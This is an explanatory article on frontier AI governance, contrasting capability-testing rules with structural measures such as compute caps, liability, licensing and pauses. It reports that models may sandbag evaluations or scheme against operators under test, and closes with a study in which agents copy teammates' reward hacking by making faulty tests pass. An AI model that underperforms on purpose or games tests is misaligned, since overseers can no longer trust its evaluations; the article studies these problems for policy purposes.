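# Evaluation-based AI governance and structural measures: testing, compute caps, liability, licensing, pauses and antitrust

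## What separates a testing-based rule from a structural one

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company commitments that constrain how developers build and release AI systems. The part that deals with catastrophic harm focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and since 2023 it has relied heavily on testing. A developer or a government body runs a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into networks. Evaluation-based governance consists of rules or commitments that make what a developer may or must do depend on the results of testing its models.

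Structural measures constrain developers or change their incentives whether or not a test has found danger. A limit on computing power, for example, applies to developers whose models have passed every test as well as those whose models have failed. So does a duty to pay for any damage a product causes. Critics of the testing approach argue that it has crowded out structural measures, which would otherwise have received more effort, money or support. Judging that claim requires telling testing-based rules from structural ones, which is hard because most real instruments mix them.

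### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model in four steps. Evaluators first list the ways the model could cause harm. They then design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful activities, because some activities, such as helping to build a bioweapon, are too dangerous to test directly. Next, they try to get the model to perform those tasks. Finally, success triggers some action, such as holding back the release or stopping training until the developer has resolved the risk. In practice, evaluators also need a threshold for how well the model must perform to trigger that action, preferably written down before the test starts.

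A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because its safety training makes it refuse, or because the testers gave it poor tools. Only a lack of ability is reassuring, so evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance. This is called elicitation, and it takes much of the skill in testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of several AI safety institutes, a general term for government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. In cyber tests, its staff have switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the models open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it too.

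A clean result is therefore evidence of safety only if three assumptions hold. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant threat. A model that fails the proxy task must also be unable to cause the real harm by some unforeseen route. And elicitation must have come close enough to the limits of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could perhaps justify these assumptions where the worry is human misuse, because testers can work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only a monitored one. They don't see how anyone could justify the elicitation assumption for a model acting on its own, because testers would have to find the true limit of its abilities and the model may underperform on purpose.

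Timing is also a problem, because a test requires an existing model. To act before a dangerous model exists, evaluators look for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear first, and developers promise to stop when those appear. This works if the precursors do come first and if enough training separates them from the dangerous skill for a periodic test to fall in between. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no method for predicting whether that gap exists or how large it is.

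OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the whole sequence in August and September 2026, with cyberattack as the threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do about the results. Its top level for cyber abilities is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit, without human help, zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A model at the lower level, "High", needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, whatever the release plans.

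OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra after early tests, and was pausing any internal work with it that did not meet new security controls. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI's staff built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from ordinary user to full control of a hardened operating system.

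On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release and added monitoring that can halt a task. It had also trained Astra to refuse more often, and the model turned down 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. At first, only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI released the model on September 3, as announced in its *Safety overview* (2026).

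In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in a suite about finding new flaws in real systems, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level, "Elite". These scores left open whether many hardened systems were still out of Astra's reach, and later evidence favoured OpenAI's reading. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that Astra and its successor had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in, though the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs and its successor in 12 of 12, at median costs of $429 and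 $168; GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Someone therefore has to judge, and under OpenAI's framework OpenAI does so itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's judgment that Astra was dangerous is fairly credible because it delayed the company by some weeks, but its judgment that the safeguards were good enough served its own interest.

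### Would the rule still bind?

Most rules can be classed as testing-based or structural by whether they would still bind if every test came back clean or if testing were impossible. OpenAI's commitment would not, because its framework would have given the company no reason to delay Astra if the model had scored low on every test for dangerous capabilities. A measure's dependence on detection is the degree to which it stops working if no test can show that a model is dangerous. A safety framework depends on detection almost entirely.

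Rules about computing power show the contrast best. The computation used to train a model is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A compute threshold and a compute cap can be set at the same number of FLOP, but training above the threshold triggers extra duties, such as testing, while nobody may exceed the cap.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, keep track of serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. About 20 models appeared to be over the threshold at the end of 2024. Only some of these duties depend on test results. The developer must test the model, track incidents and keep it secure whatever the results,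 but a developer with clean results has little to mitigate and can go on to train something larger. Under a compute cap at the same threshold, it would have to stop there even if nobody had evaluated the model.

A cap does still need measurement, since someone has to count the operations and check the count. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national rules, has a useful distinction here between evaluation, which measures what a model does, and verification, which checks whether claims about it hold. A cap needs someone to verify the developer's figures and can do without evaluation. (Choosing the number in the first place is another matter. The usual reason for having a cap is some belief about how large a model has to be before it becomes dangerous.)

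A transparency law requires developers to publish such things as their safety frameworks and test results. It applies whatever the tests show, but it constrains developers rather little. If testing were impossible, they would not have much to publish beyond plans and incident reports. The survey counts a provision as evaluation or verification only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check something and specifies what. A duty to hold regular audits doesn't qualify if it doesn't say what the auditors must examine. By that standard, a duty only to publish is not a testing rule. It seems fairer to call it structural in form but dependent on tests for most of its effect.

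Suppose a law forbids release unless the developer holds insurance for a large sum. Clean tests would probably lower the premium, but they wouldn't remove the duty to insure. If testing were impossible, the insurer would have to set a price without knowing the risk, and would charge more or refuse. The rule therefore gets stricter as detection gets worse, while a safety framework gets looser. An insurance requirement works poorly for uninsurable risks, where the harm could be so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it. Requiring cover for the whole harm amounts to a ban, and if the required cover is capped, the premium doesn't reflect the worst outcomes.

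Liability can be structural or testing-based, depending on its form. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so clean test results are no defence. Under negligence, it must pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a court deciding that would probably want to see the tests. A legislature can also tie liability to testing through a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that has met a set standard, such as passing an audit. If the audit misses a danger, the developer then has less reason to look for it.

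A ban on any system that can do some dangerous thing, such as break into hardened networks unaided, is the testing-based rule most easily mistaken for a structural one. To enforce it, an official has to establish that a particular system has the ability, which takes an evaluation. If no evaluation found the ability, the ban would prohibit nothing. If testing were impossible, the ban's effect would depend on who had the burden of proof. The state could never enforce the ban if it had to prove the ability, and a developer could never release anything if it had to prove the ability was absent.

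The burden of proof also matters for rules other than bans. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators halt development when evaluations reveal unacceptable danger, and also when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests. A developer could satisfy such a rule with a clean, well-supported result, but the rule would apply in full where testing was impossible. OpenAI moved slightly in this direction on August 7, when it treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to pause some of its work. How much a rule depends on detecting danger is therefore a matter of degree, and a drafter can adjust it by changing what happens when nobody knows whether a system is dangerous.

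A conditional pause is a commitment or duty to stop training or release if a stated test result or event occurs. A moratorium halts an activity for everyone within its scope without waiting for a test result. Licensing bans an activity except for those an authority has approved. Antitrust law restrains monopolies, mergers and agreements among competitors. The table orders the instruments very roughly from most to least dependent on detection.

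| Instrument | What triggers it | When it acts | Who decides | What they must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A test result at the developer's own threshold | Before release, sometimes during training | The developer | What the model can do; whether safeguards suffice |
| Ban by capability | Proof that a system has the ability | Once there is a system to test | Regulator or court | What the system can do |
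| Conditional pause | A stated test result or event | During training or before release | Developer or regulator | What the model can do, or that the event happened |
| Compute threshold | Training computation above a set amount | Mostly before release | Regulator | The FLOP count, then the test results |
| Transparency law | Developing or releasing a covered model | Around release; after incidents | Regulator | Whether the developer published what it had to |
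| Licensing | An application to do the licensed activity | Before training or before release | Licensing authority | Whatever the licence demands, perhaps test results |
| Duty to insure | Release of a covered model | Before release | Insurer; regulator checks the cover | The likely size and chance of losses |
| Strict liability | Harm | After harm, though the prospect of paying acts earlier | Court | That the model caused the harm, and how much |
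| Antitrust | A merger, an agreement or abuse of dominance | Before a merger; after other conduct | Competition authority or court | Market shares and conduct |
| Compute cap | A training run above the limit | Before training | Regulator | The FLOP count |
| Moratorium | The date it takes effect | Before training or before release | Legislature | Whether an activity falls within its scope |

In the United States, preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law, can strike out a state's version of almost any row.

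### How testing became the common approach

Companies moved first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI the first version of its framework that December, and Google DeepMind its own in 2024. Britain set up its institute, AISI, in 2023, and within about two years its researchers had studied more than 30 frontier systems, by AISI's count. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. No known model was over that threshold at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The EU adopted its lower threshold in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable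 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Testing appealed partly for practical reasons. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates of the likelihood and impact of a rare or novel catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. A capability test at least produces a score, and a company can run one without waiting for a legislature.

President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and for a while federal policy leaned away from such checks. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, this changed because of new models that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber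 abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release to trusted partners. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it.

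Officials finalized the framework in August but had not released it publicly when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the framework a de facto licensing system, although the order expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing. On paper, the framework is about as evaluation-based as an instrument can be. It covers only models above a classified threshold, and their developers' participation is voluntary.

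Europe has gone further in law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments that year postponed many of the Act's other duties but left those on the largest general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review. In April 2026, MLex reported that the 10^25 threshold still reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, though experts and EU governments had urged it to.

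## The argument that testing crowds out stronger measures

The spread of testing through company policy and law counts against it only if the same effort would have done more good elsewhere. Critics who think so seldom spell out the steps, but their argument needs four premises:

1. Attention, expertise, money and political capital are limited, and people can move them from one policy to another.
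2. Testing took a large share of them.
3. Without testing, much of that share would have gone to structural measures, which would then have fared better.
4. Those measures would reduce risk more than the testing did.

The first premise is uncertain because resources, though limited, may not move easily between testing and other measures. Someone who builds cyber tests may make a poor lobbyist, and a finance ministry that pays for a testing institute probably wouldn't have given the same money to a campaign for compute caps. Good evidence for the premise would be a funder closing an advocacy programme to pay for benchmarks, or a legislator's office dropping a liability bill to work on a testing one. Checking the second premise requires budgets and headcounts for both testing and whatever it competed with. The third is about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, so the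 evidence has to come from comparisons, for example between legislatures that had a testing institute and similar ones that didn't. The fourth depends on the merits of each measure, which differ a great deal.

The size of the effect also depends on testing's share of policy effort multiplied by the fraction of that effort that would otherwise have gone to structural measures. Suppose testing took 60% of all AI safety policy effort, structural measures got 10%, and a third of the testing effort would otherwise have gone to them. Their share would then have been 30%. But if testing took only 20%, and a tenth of that would have moved, their share would have risen from 10% to 12%, and it's hard to believe that many bills failed because they lacked those two percentage points.

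### The attack on evaluation organisations

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, complains that people who fear human extinction from AI have avoided saying so plainly to politicians. He advises ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence. He has extended the complaint to organisations that run evaluations, mainly METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Britain's AISI.

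He argues that testing makes sense only alongside laws that do not exist. The first two assumptions in Apollo's published account of how its work is supposed to reduce risk are that regulations require independent outside audits and that they require action when the results are worrying. He finds no such regulations, and he knew of no outside evaluation that had forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. (OpenAI delayed Astra, but it acted on its own tests under its own policy.) Evaluators therefore depend on other people to pass the laws that would give their results some force, and he thinks evaluators have drawn money and attention away from those same people.

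He also doubts that the evaluators are independent. Developers decide which outsiders get access to a model, when, and under what non-disclosure terms. METR's chief executive said in an interview that she wouldn't describe its work up to then as meaningful oversight, partly because a non-disclosure agreement left its staff without formal authority to alert anyone. Many evaluators used to work at the companies whose models they test. An organisation that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason not to campaign for rules the developer opposes. That would make people who move into testing less likely to advocate for such rules, even in their spare time.

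Alfour would prefer to tell lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction and ask for a ban on superintelligence. He reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign. He has an interest in these figures, since he recommends ControlAI as a better use of the money. One reader of *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* objected that 35 MPs' signatures on a statement were poor evidence that the approach was working. Still, the figures show that a small group could get lawmakers to listen to the case for strong measures while testing was at its most fashionable. This supports the argument that more advocacy would have achieved something, but it also suggests that testing hadn't stopped lawmakers from considering stronger measures.

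### What the testers say in return

The most direct reply to the claim that there is no regulation is that AI laws already exist. The EU's AI Act has a code of practice that calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, and California, New York, Texas and South Korea have also passed AI laws. Defenders of testing add that evaluators often helped to get such laws passed, though they offer this as an impression and don't document it. The existence of these laws is a weaker answer to Apollo's second assumption, that the law will require action after a bad result. California's and New York's laws mainly require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. EU law comes closer, since the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market.

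Another reply is that legislators who want to constrain developers need somebody to check compliance, and will find it easier to vote for a law if a competent body already exists. The law then only has to make compulsory what is now voluntary. Otherwise, the legislature would have to create a broad authority and let it work out the technical details later. That takes more political will, and the authority may end up following procedures without constraining anyone.

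This reply challenges the third premise, because it implies that testing adds to the resources available for binding law. But it works best for laws that need tests. Skilled evaluators do little to make a compute cap or strict liability more achievable. A minister who asks what the state could enforce next year will hear about testing first, because testing is what people have built. Critics could fairly call that crowding out too, even if no money was ever diverted from campaigns for structural measures.

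The evaluators originally planned to do more than measure models. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes, who founded METR, hoped to make evaluations concrete enough for developers to agree that a given result would trigger a given safeguard. A developer that expects its rivals to keep to the same standard is under less pressure to cut corners. To design these evaluations, Barnes proposed working out the most plausible path to catastrophe for each generation of systems, identifying the properties a model would need to make that path possible, and turning those properties into a test or threshold.

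People who were close to this effort now draw opposite conclusions from its results. Some think it took up years that safety advocates should have spent pressing for liability, taxes on chips or limits on data centres, and that governments never supplied the "then". Others answer that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards has changed what companies do and shaped several laws, whereas attempts to slow AI down directly have achieved almost nothing. They disagree mostly about the third premise, and legislative records are better evidence on it than either side's memories.

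### Who has to prove what

The critics' best-known complaint is about the burden of proof. In 2023 many leading AI researchers warned that the technology could cause human extinction, though they disagreed about how likely this was and how to prevent it. Alfour concludes that companies should have to prove their research won't kill everyone before they continue with it. In his view, evaluators instead accept that a company may go ahead until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. AISI has stated that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety and that it does not aim to declare any system safe. Alfour thinks that if nobody can certify safety, the public shouldn't have to find the danger.

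Supporters of evaluations have made much the same argument. The possible loss is far larger than the gain from a useful system arriving a few years sooner. Some dangerous properties may escape every test, particularly if a model conceals them. Developers also have more staff, more money and better access to their models than any outside auditor, so they are better placed to produce evidence that a model is safe or dangerous. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the sequel to *Declare and Justify*, concludes that evaluations are valuable but unsuitable as the main way of ensuring safety, because they can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. If that is right, the most important issue is how the law treats a model that nobody has shown to be either dangerous or safe.

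Defenders of testing reply that the public bears the burden of proof with or without testing. In common-law countries an activity is broadly lawful until somebody persuades the legislature to restrict it, and drug regulation in the United States followed this course. Drugs were once sold with few checks. Congress tightened the rules in stages, and it did not require manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe until 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster. The earlier, weaker laws prepared the way for this requirement, and on this view evaluators are doing the same for stricter AI rules.

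The reply conflates two burdens of proof. The political burden of persuading a legislature to act does fall on whoever wants the law. But drafters decide who bears the legal burden, and testing doesn't force them to put it on the public. Barnett and Thiergart would keep the tests and still halt a developer who couldn't justify the assumptions behind them. The burden-of-proof argument is therefore a strong one about defaults but a weaker one about crowding out. It supports crowding out only if years of searching for danger, finding nothing conclusive and releasing the model anyway have led politicians to see that order as natural.

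### How results lose their force

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht thinks something like this was already happening in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model was new. He argues that safety policy without evaluations would be blunt, stall progress and invite attack, but he worries that evaluators were using up their credibility faster than they built it.

The same test result can support two readings. Suppose a model schemes against its operators when testers give it a strong reason to. People who already feared scheming see this as confirmation of a dangerous ability, while others think the model only did what the testers prompted it to do. Leicht compares this to the drawing that some people see as a duck and others as a rabbit. He thinks both readings are too simple. Evaluators can often draw out a frightening ability just because the model has become better in general, but users also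 prompt models in strange ways, and nobody should release a model that could cause a disaster after one bad prompt. As long as the ambiguity lasts, legislators will find it hard to agree on a threshold. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *The Standards Metaphor* that treating evaluations as standards is useful in places but obscures important policy decisions.

Leicht sees a larger risk that everyone will get used to doing nothing about alarming results. Companies were publishing such results alongside new models and then releasing the models as planned. He argues that evaluators should have demanded a halt if the results showed a serious present danger, and that the results were presented too dramatically if, as he believed, they showed only where the technology was heading. Either way, evaluators lose credibility. If o1 did no great damage, opponents of regulation could answer later warnings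 by pointing out that evaluators had worried about o1 too. Leicht proposes that evaluators, or a neutral body that compiles their results, attach a clear recommendation to every set of results, on a scale from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Outsiders could later check who had been right.

Leicht argues that testing uses up political capital by producing warnings without consequences, which makes audiences more sceptical of later proposals, including structural ones. Unlike Alfour's mechanism, this doesn't require anyone to move a budget or change jobs. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is the kind of event that would restore some of that capital, because an alarming result delayed a release.

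The same donors often fund both evaluation organisations and the policy groups that recommend evaluations, which lets opponents describe the whole programme as self-dealing. As a concrete case of political damage, Leicht mentions Dan Hendrycks, a Californian AI safety researcher who helped draft SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models, while also being involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it arguably lost the bill considerable support in the meantime. Since the bill also dealt with developers' liability, a link to the testing industry may here have directly hurt a structural measure.

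However, Leicht's explanation of why testing did well counts against the third premise. Evaluations look scientifically neutral, every political group can accept them in principle, and they cost industry little so long as the requirements stay light. A politician who backed testing for those reasons was unlikely to sponsor strict liability or a compute cap. Much of the political support for testing probably could not have gone to structural measures.

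### When legislators wait for evidence

Testing could also hold back other measures by raising the standard of proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, examine the demand that governments act on AI only once there is strong evidence of harm. In 2024, several members of Congress opposed SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and Governor Gavin Newsom appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed it. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries made similar appeals for decades. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

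They argue that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and many of them have worked for or taken money from the firms that regulation would affect. Unprecedented harms leave no record until they occur. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes led engineers to discount the warnings about the tenth. A run of clean evaluations could make regulators complacent in the same way.

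But Casper and colleagues do not conclude that governments should test less. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures that a government could pass immediately, starting with an institute that studies risks and evaluates systems. Others include registering models, documenting computing power, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents, and letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors.

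Their position therefore only partly supports the crowding-out argument. It lends weight to the fear that opponents will use the promise of better tests as an excuse to wait, but they also concede that waiting can be reasonable for substantive rules, which would presumably include a compute cap. Their survey of seven jurisdictions' progress by February 2025 also offers mixed evidence. Britain, Canada and the United States each had just one of the 15 measures fully in place, and in all three it was the institute, as one would expect if governments had set up institutes instead of rules. However, the EU had an institute and eight of the other measures, and South Korea had an institute and two others. An institute evidently doesn't prevent a government from legislating, though it may give a reluctant government an excuse not to.

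### How large a share testing took

The figures for the second premise are poor. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of spending or staff that compares testing with policy advocacy, and the existing estimates are guesses by people who have taken a side in the dispute.

Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023 and later issued a wider call for work on capability evaluations. The British and American institutes used some of the benchmarks from the first round to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The calls show that a major donor wanted this work done, but not what fraction of its grants went to it or what the money would otherwise have funded.

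The estimates for staff are only impressions. One critic who had assessed grants to METR and Apollo guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had shifted to conditional commitments and the evaluations behind them. He also thought that nearly half of all safety staff worked at Anthropic, and that most of their work revolved around the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. When challenged in the same conversation, he cut the share of their work related to the policy to between 15% and 20%. On his own assumptions, that lowers Anthropic's contribution to the shift from perhaps a quarter or more of the field's talent to at most a tenth, so his overall estimate is weak evidence.

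The argument over METR's own staff is more informative. The critics recognised about half the names as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years and would probably be doing related work if METR did not exist. METR's head replied that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time jobs in technical AI safety, and named 30 people with several years of such experience who had gone to Anthropic. Both counts may be roughly right, because METR's veterans include former grantmakers, organisers and students, most of whom are left out of a count of technical researchers. These people matter most to the crowding-out argument, since a campaign for liability or licensing needs organisers and communicators more than engineers. Frontier developers seem to have drawn away much more technical talent than evaluators have.

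A person can think testing has taken too much effort without wanting that effort to go to structural measures. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) was written by someone who built one of METR's test tasks and somewhat regrets it. Its main example is METR's best-known graph, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited this trend as the one exponential curve to bet on. If the graph mostly helps investors decide where to put their money, measuring capabilities could speed up what evaluators fear. The essay accepts that the best counterargument is that governments may learn from the graph too. Its remedy is for evaluators to build tests that push developers towards safer designs, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model. That would move resources from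 one kind of testing to another rather than to structural measures.

### One bill or two

How much the premises matter depends on how political time works, and two imaginary legislatures show the difference.

The first will pass at most one AI bill before the next election. Advocates can back either a testing bill with a 60% chance of passing or a liability bill with a 20% chance. The liability bill would prevent two and a half times as much harm. Choosing testing crowds out liability completely, but it is still the slightly better choice. If the harm that the testing bill would prevent counts as 1, that bill is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 in expectation, and the liability bill is worth 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. With a 25% chance of passing, the liability bill would be worth 0.625 and would be the better choice. The fourth premise therefore has to account for the odds of passing as well as how well a structural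 measure would work once in force.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked in 2026 why safety advocates should back something as weak as the FRONTIER Act when momentum seemed likely to produce some law anyway. If he was right about the momentum, the weak bill's odds of passing were less of a reason to support it, and advocates could ask for more with less risk of ending up with no law.

In the second legislature, passing the testing bill can create time for another bill. Suppose that once it has passed, there is a one in four chance of a test result so alarming that legislators make room for a second bill, and that they would then pass liability half the time. The testing bill is now worth about 0.79, and the case for starting with it looks much stronger. But liability's chance of becoming law is then only 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 7.5%, compared with 20% if advocates had begun with it. Starting with testing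 is still the right choice, even though it crowds out liability. Going second would improve liability's chances only if, once the testing bill had passed, the chance of both an alarming result and a liability law exceeded one in three.

METR's head describes part of its purpose similarly, saying that political will may be much greater later and that good measurement would help to direct it. Sceptics doubt that test results create the will. They think most politicians know too little about frontier AI to be alarmed by a score unless someone attaches a recommendation to it, and that releases, public demonstrations and accidents do more to create it. If one of those would have opened the second slot anyway, the testing bill made no difference to its opening, and a reassuring test result might even keep the slot closed.

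Alarm about AI capabilities can also lead to more testing. The Trump administration responded to the hacking abilities of models such as Claude Mythos with the June 2026 order, which provided for more tests.

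## Risks that testing a single model does not reveal

A dangerous capability evaluation examines one model, but some serious risks come from competition between developers, interactions among many systems, or what people do with a model after the test. Much of the case that structural measures would reduce risk more than testing is that testing models one at a time won't find these risks, so governments need another kind of rule.

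That follows only if testers can't widen their tests to cover the risk and some structural measure does cover it. Both conditions hold for only some of these risks.

### Competition and incentives

Analysts used to divide the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this draws attention to the last step before the harm, such as a person misusing a system or the system malfunctioning. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. ("Structural" describes the cause of the risk, and the remedy may or may not be a structural measure.) Making one engineer more careful can prevent an accident, but changing one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk because everyone else still faces the same pressures.

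On one disputed account of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to spread the war even though the trains ran as designed. AI might similarly weaken nuclear deterrence without any malfunction or misuse. If it helped one state track another's missile submarines, the other might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. A test could show that a model is good at tracking submarines, but not how a frightened government would respond.

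Their other main example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had disabled the brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The results might well have been reassuring if the vision system had been tested alone. Testing the car as Uber ran it would have revealed the disabled brake, but the engineers would still have had the same reasons to disable safety features.

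Within a country, regulation and liability can change those reasons for all competitors at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the main obstacle is usually that regulators lack money and competence. Between countries it is harder, because no authority governs them all. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from machine speed. Model evaluations and American liability law do little to remove that kind of pressure. Removing it would take an international agreement, with a way to check compliance and punish breaches.

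### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that does not require any AI system to disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI does most of the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, who then have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content. Companies that have grown rich by replacing people can lobby for rules that let them replace more. Eventually, people might be unable to influence much, or even to afford food and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in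 extinction.

Every model in this scenario could pass every test, because it does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring societies, by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. A statistics office could probably collect some of these figures. But a law triggered when they reached a dangerous level would still depend on detection, and nobody knows where the tipping points are. GDP itself would be a poor guide, since it might grow fast throughout the scenario.

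Kulveit and colleagues list direct remedies that would apply regardless of test results. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, or tax AI revenue progressively and spend the money on people. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may end up with the most powerful economies. Redistribution can also shift the problem elsewhere, because citizens who live on state payments depend on the state and no longer have economic leverage over it.

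A compute cap or a moratorium would act earlier, by holding back the systems that would do the replacing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of replacement scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress, which a cap would interrupt. It is unclear how much a cap would help, since companies are still finding uses for existing models.

The step from losing economic weight to losing political power is probably the most doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, and politicians still court them. But pensioners live in states that need other people's labour, while the worry is about states that no longer need any human labour, and there is no historical case of that to check against.

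### What agents learn from one another

Better testing can help more when the risk comes from many AI agents working together. An agent is a running copy of a model that plans and uses tools with little supervision. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models to study whether agents pick up cheating from their teammates.

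Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tampering with tests or writing code to suit them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer it expected. In team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, usually with a label of "accepted" or "rejected". These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind about four fifths of the agents:

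| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat labelled accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

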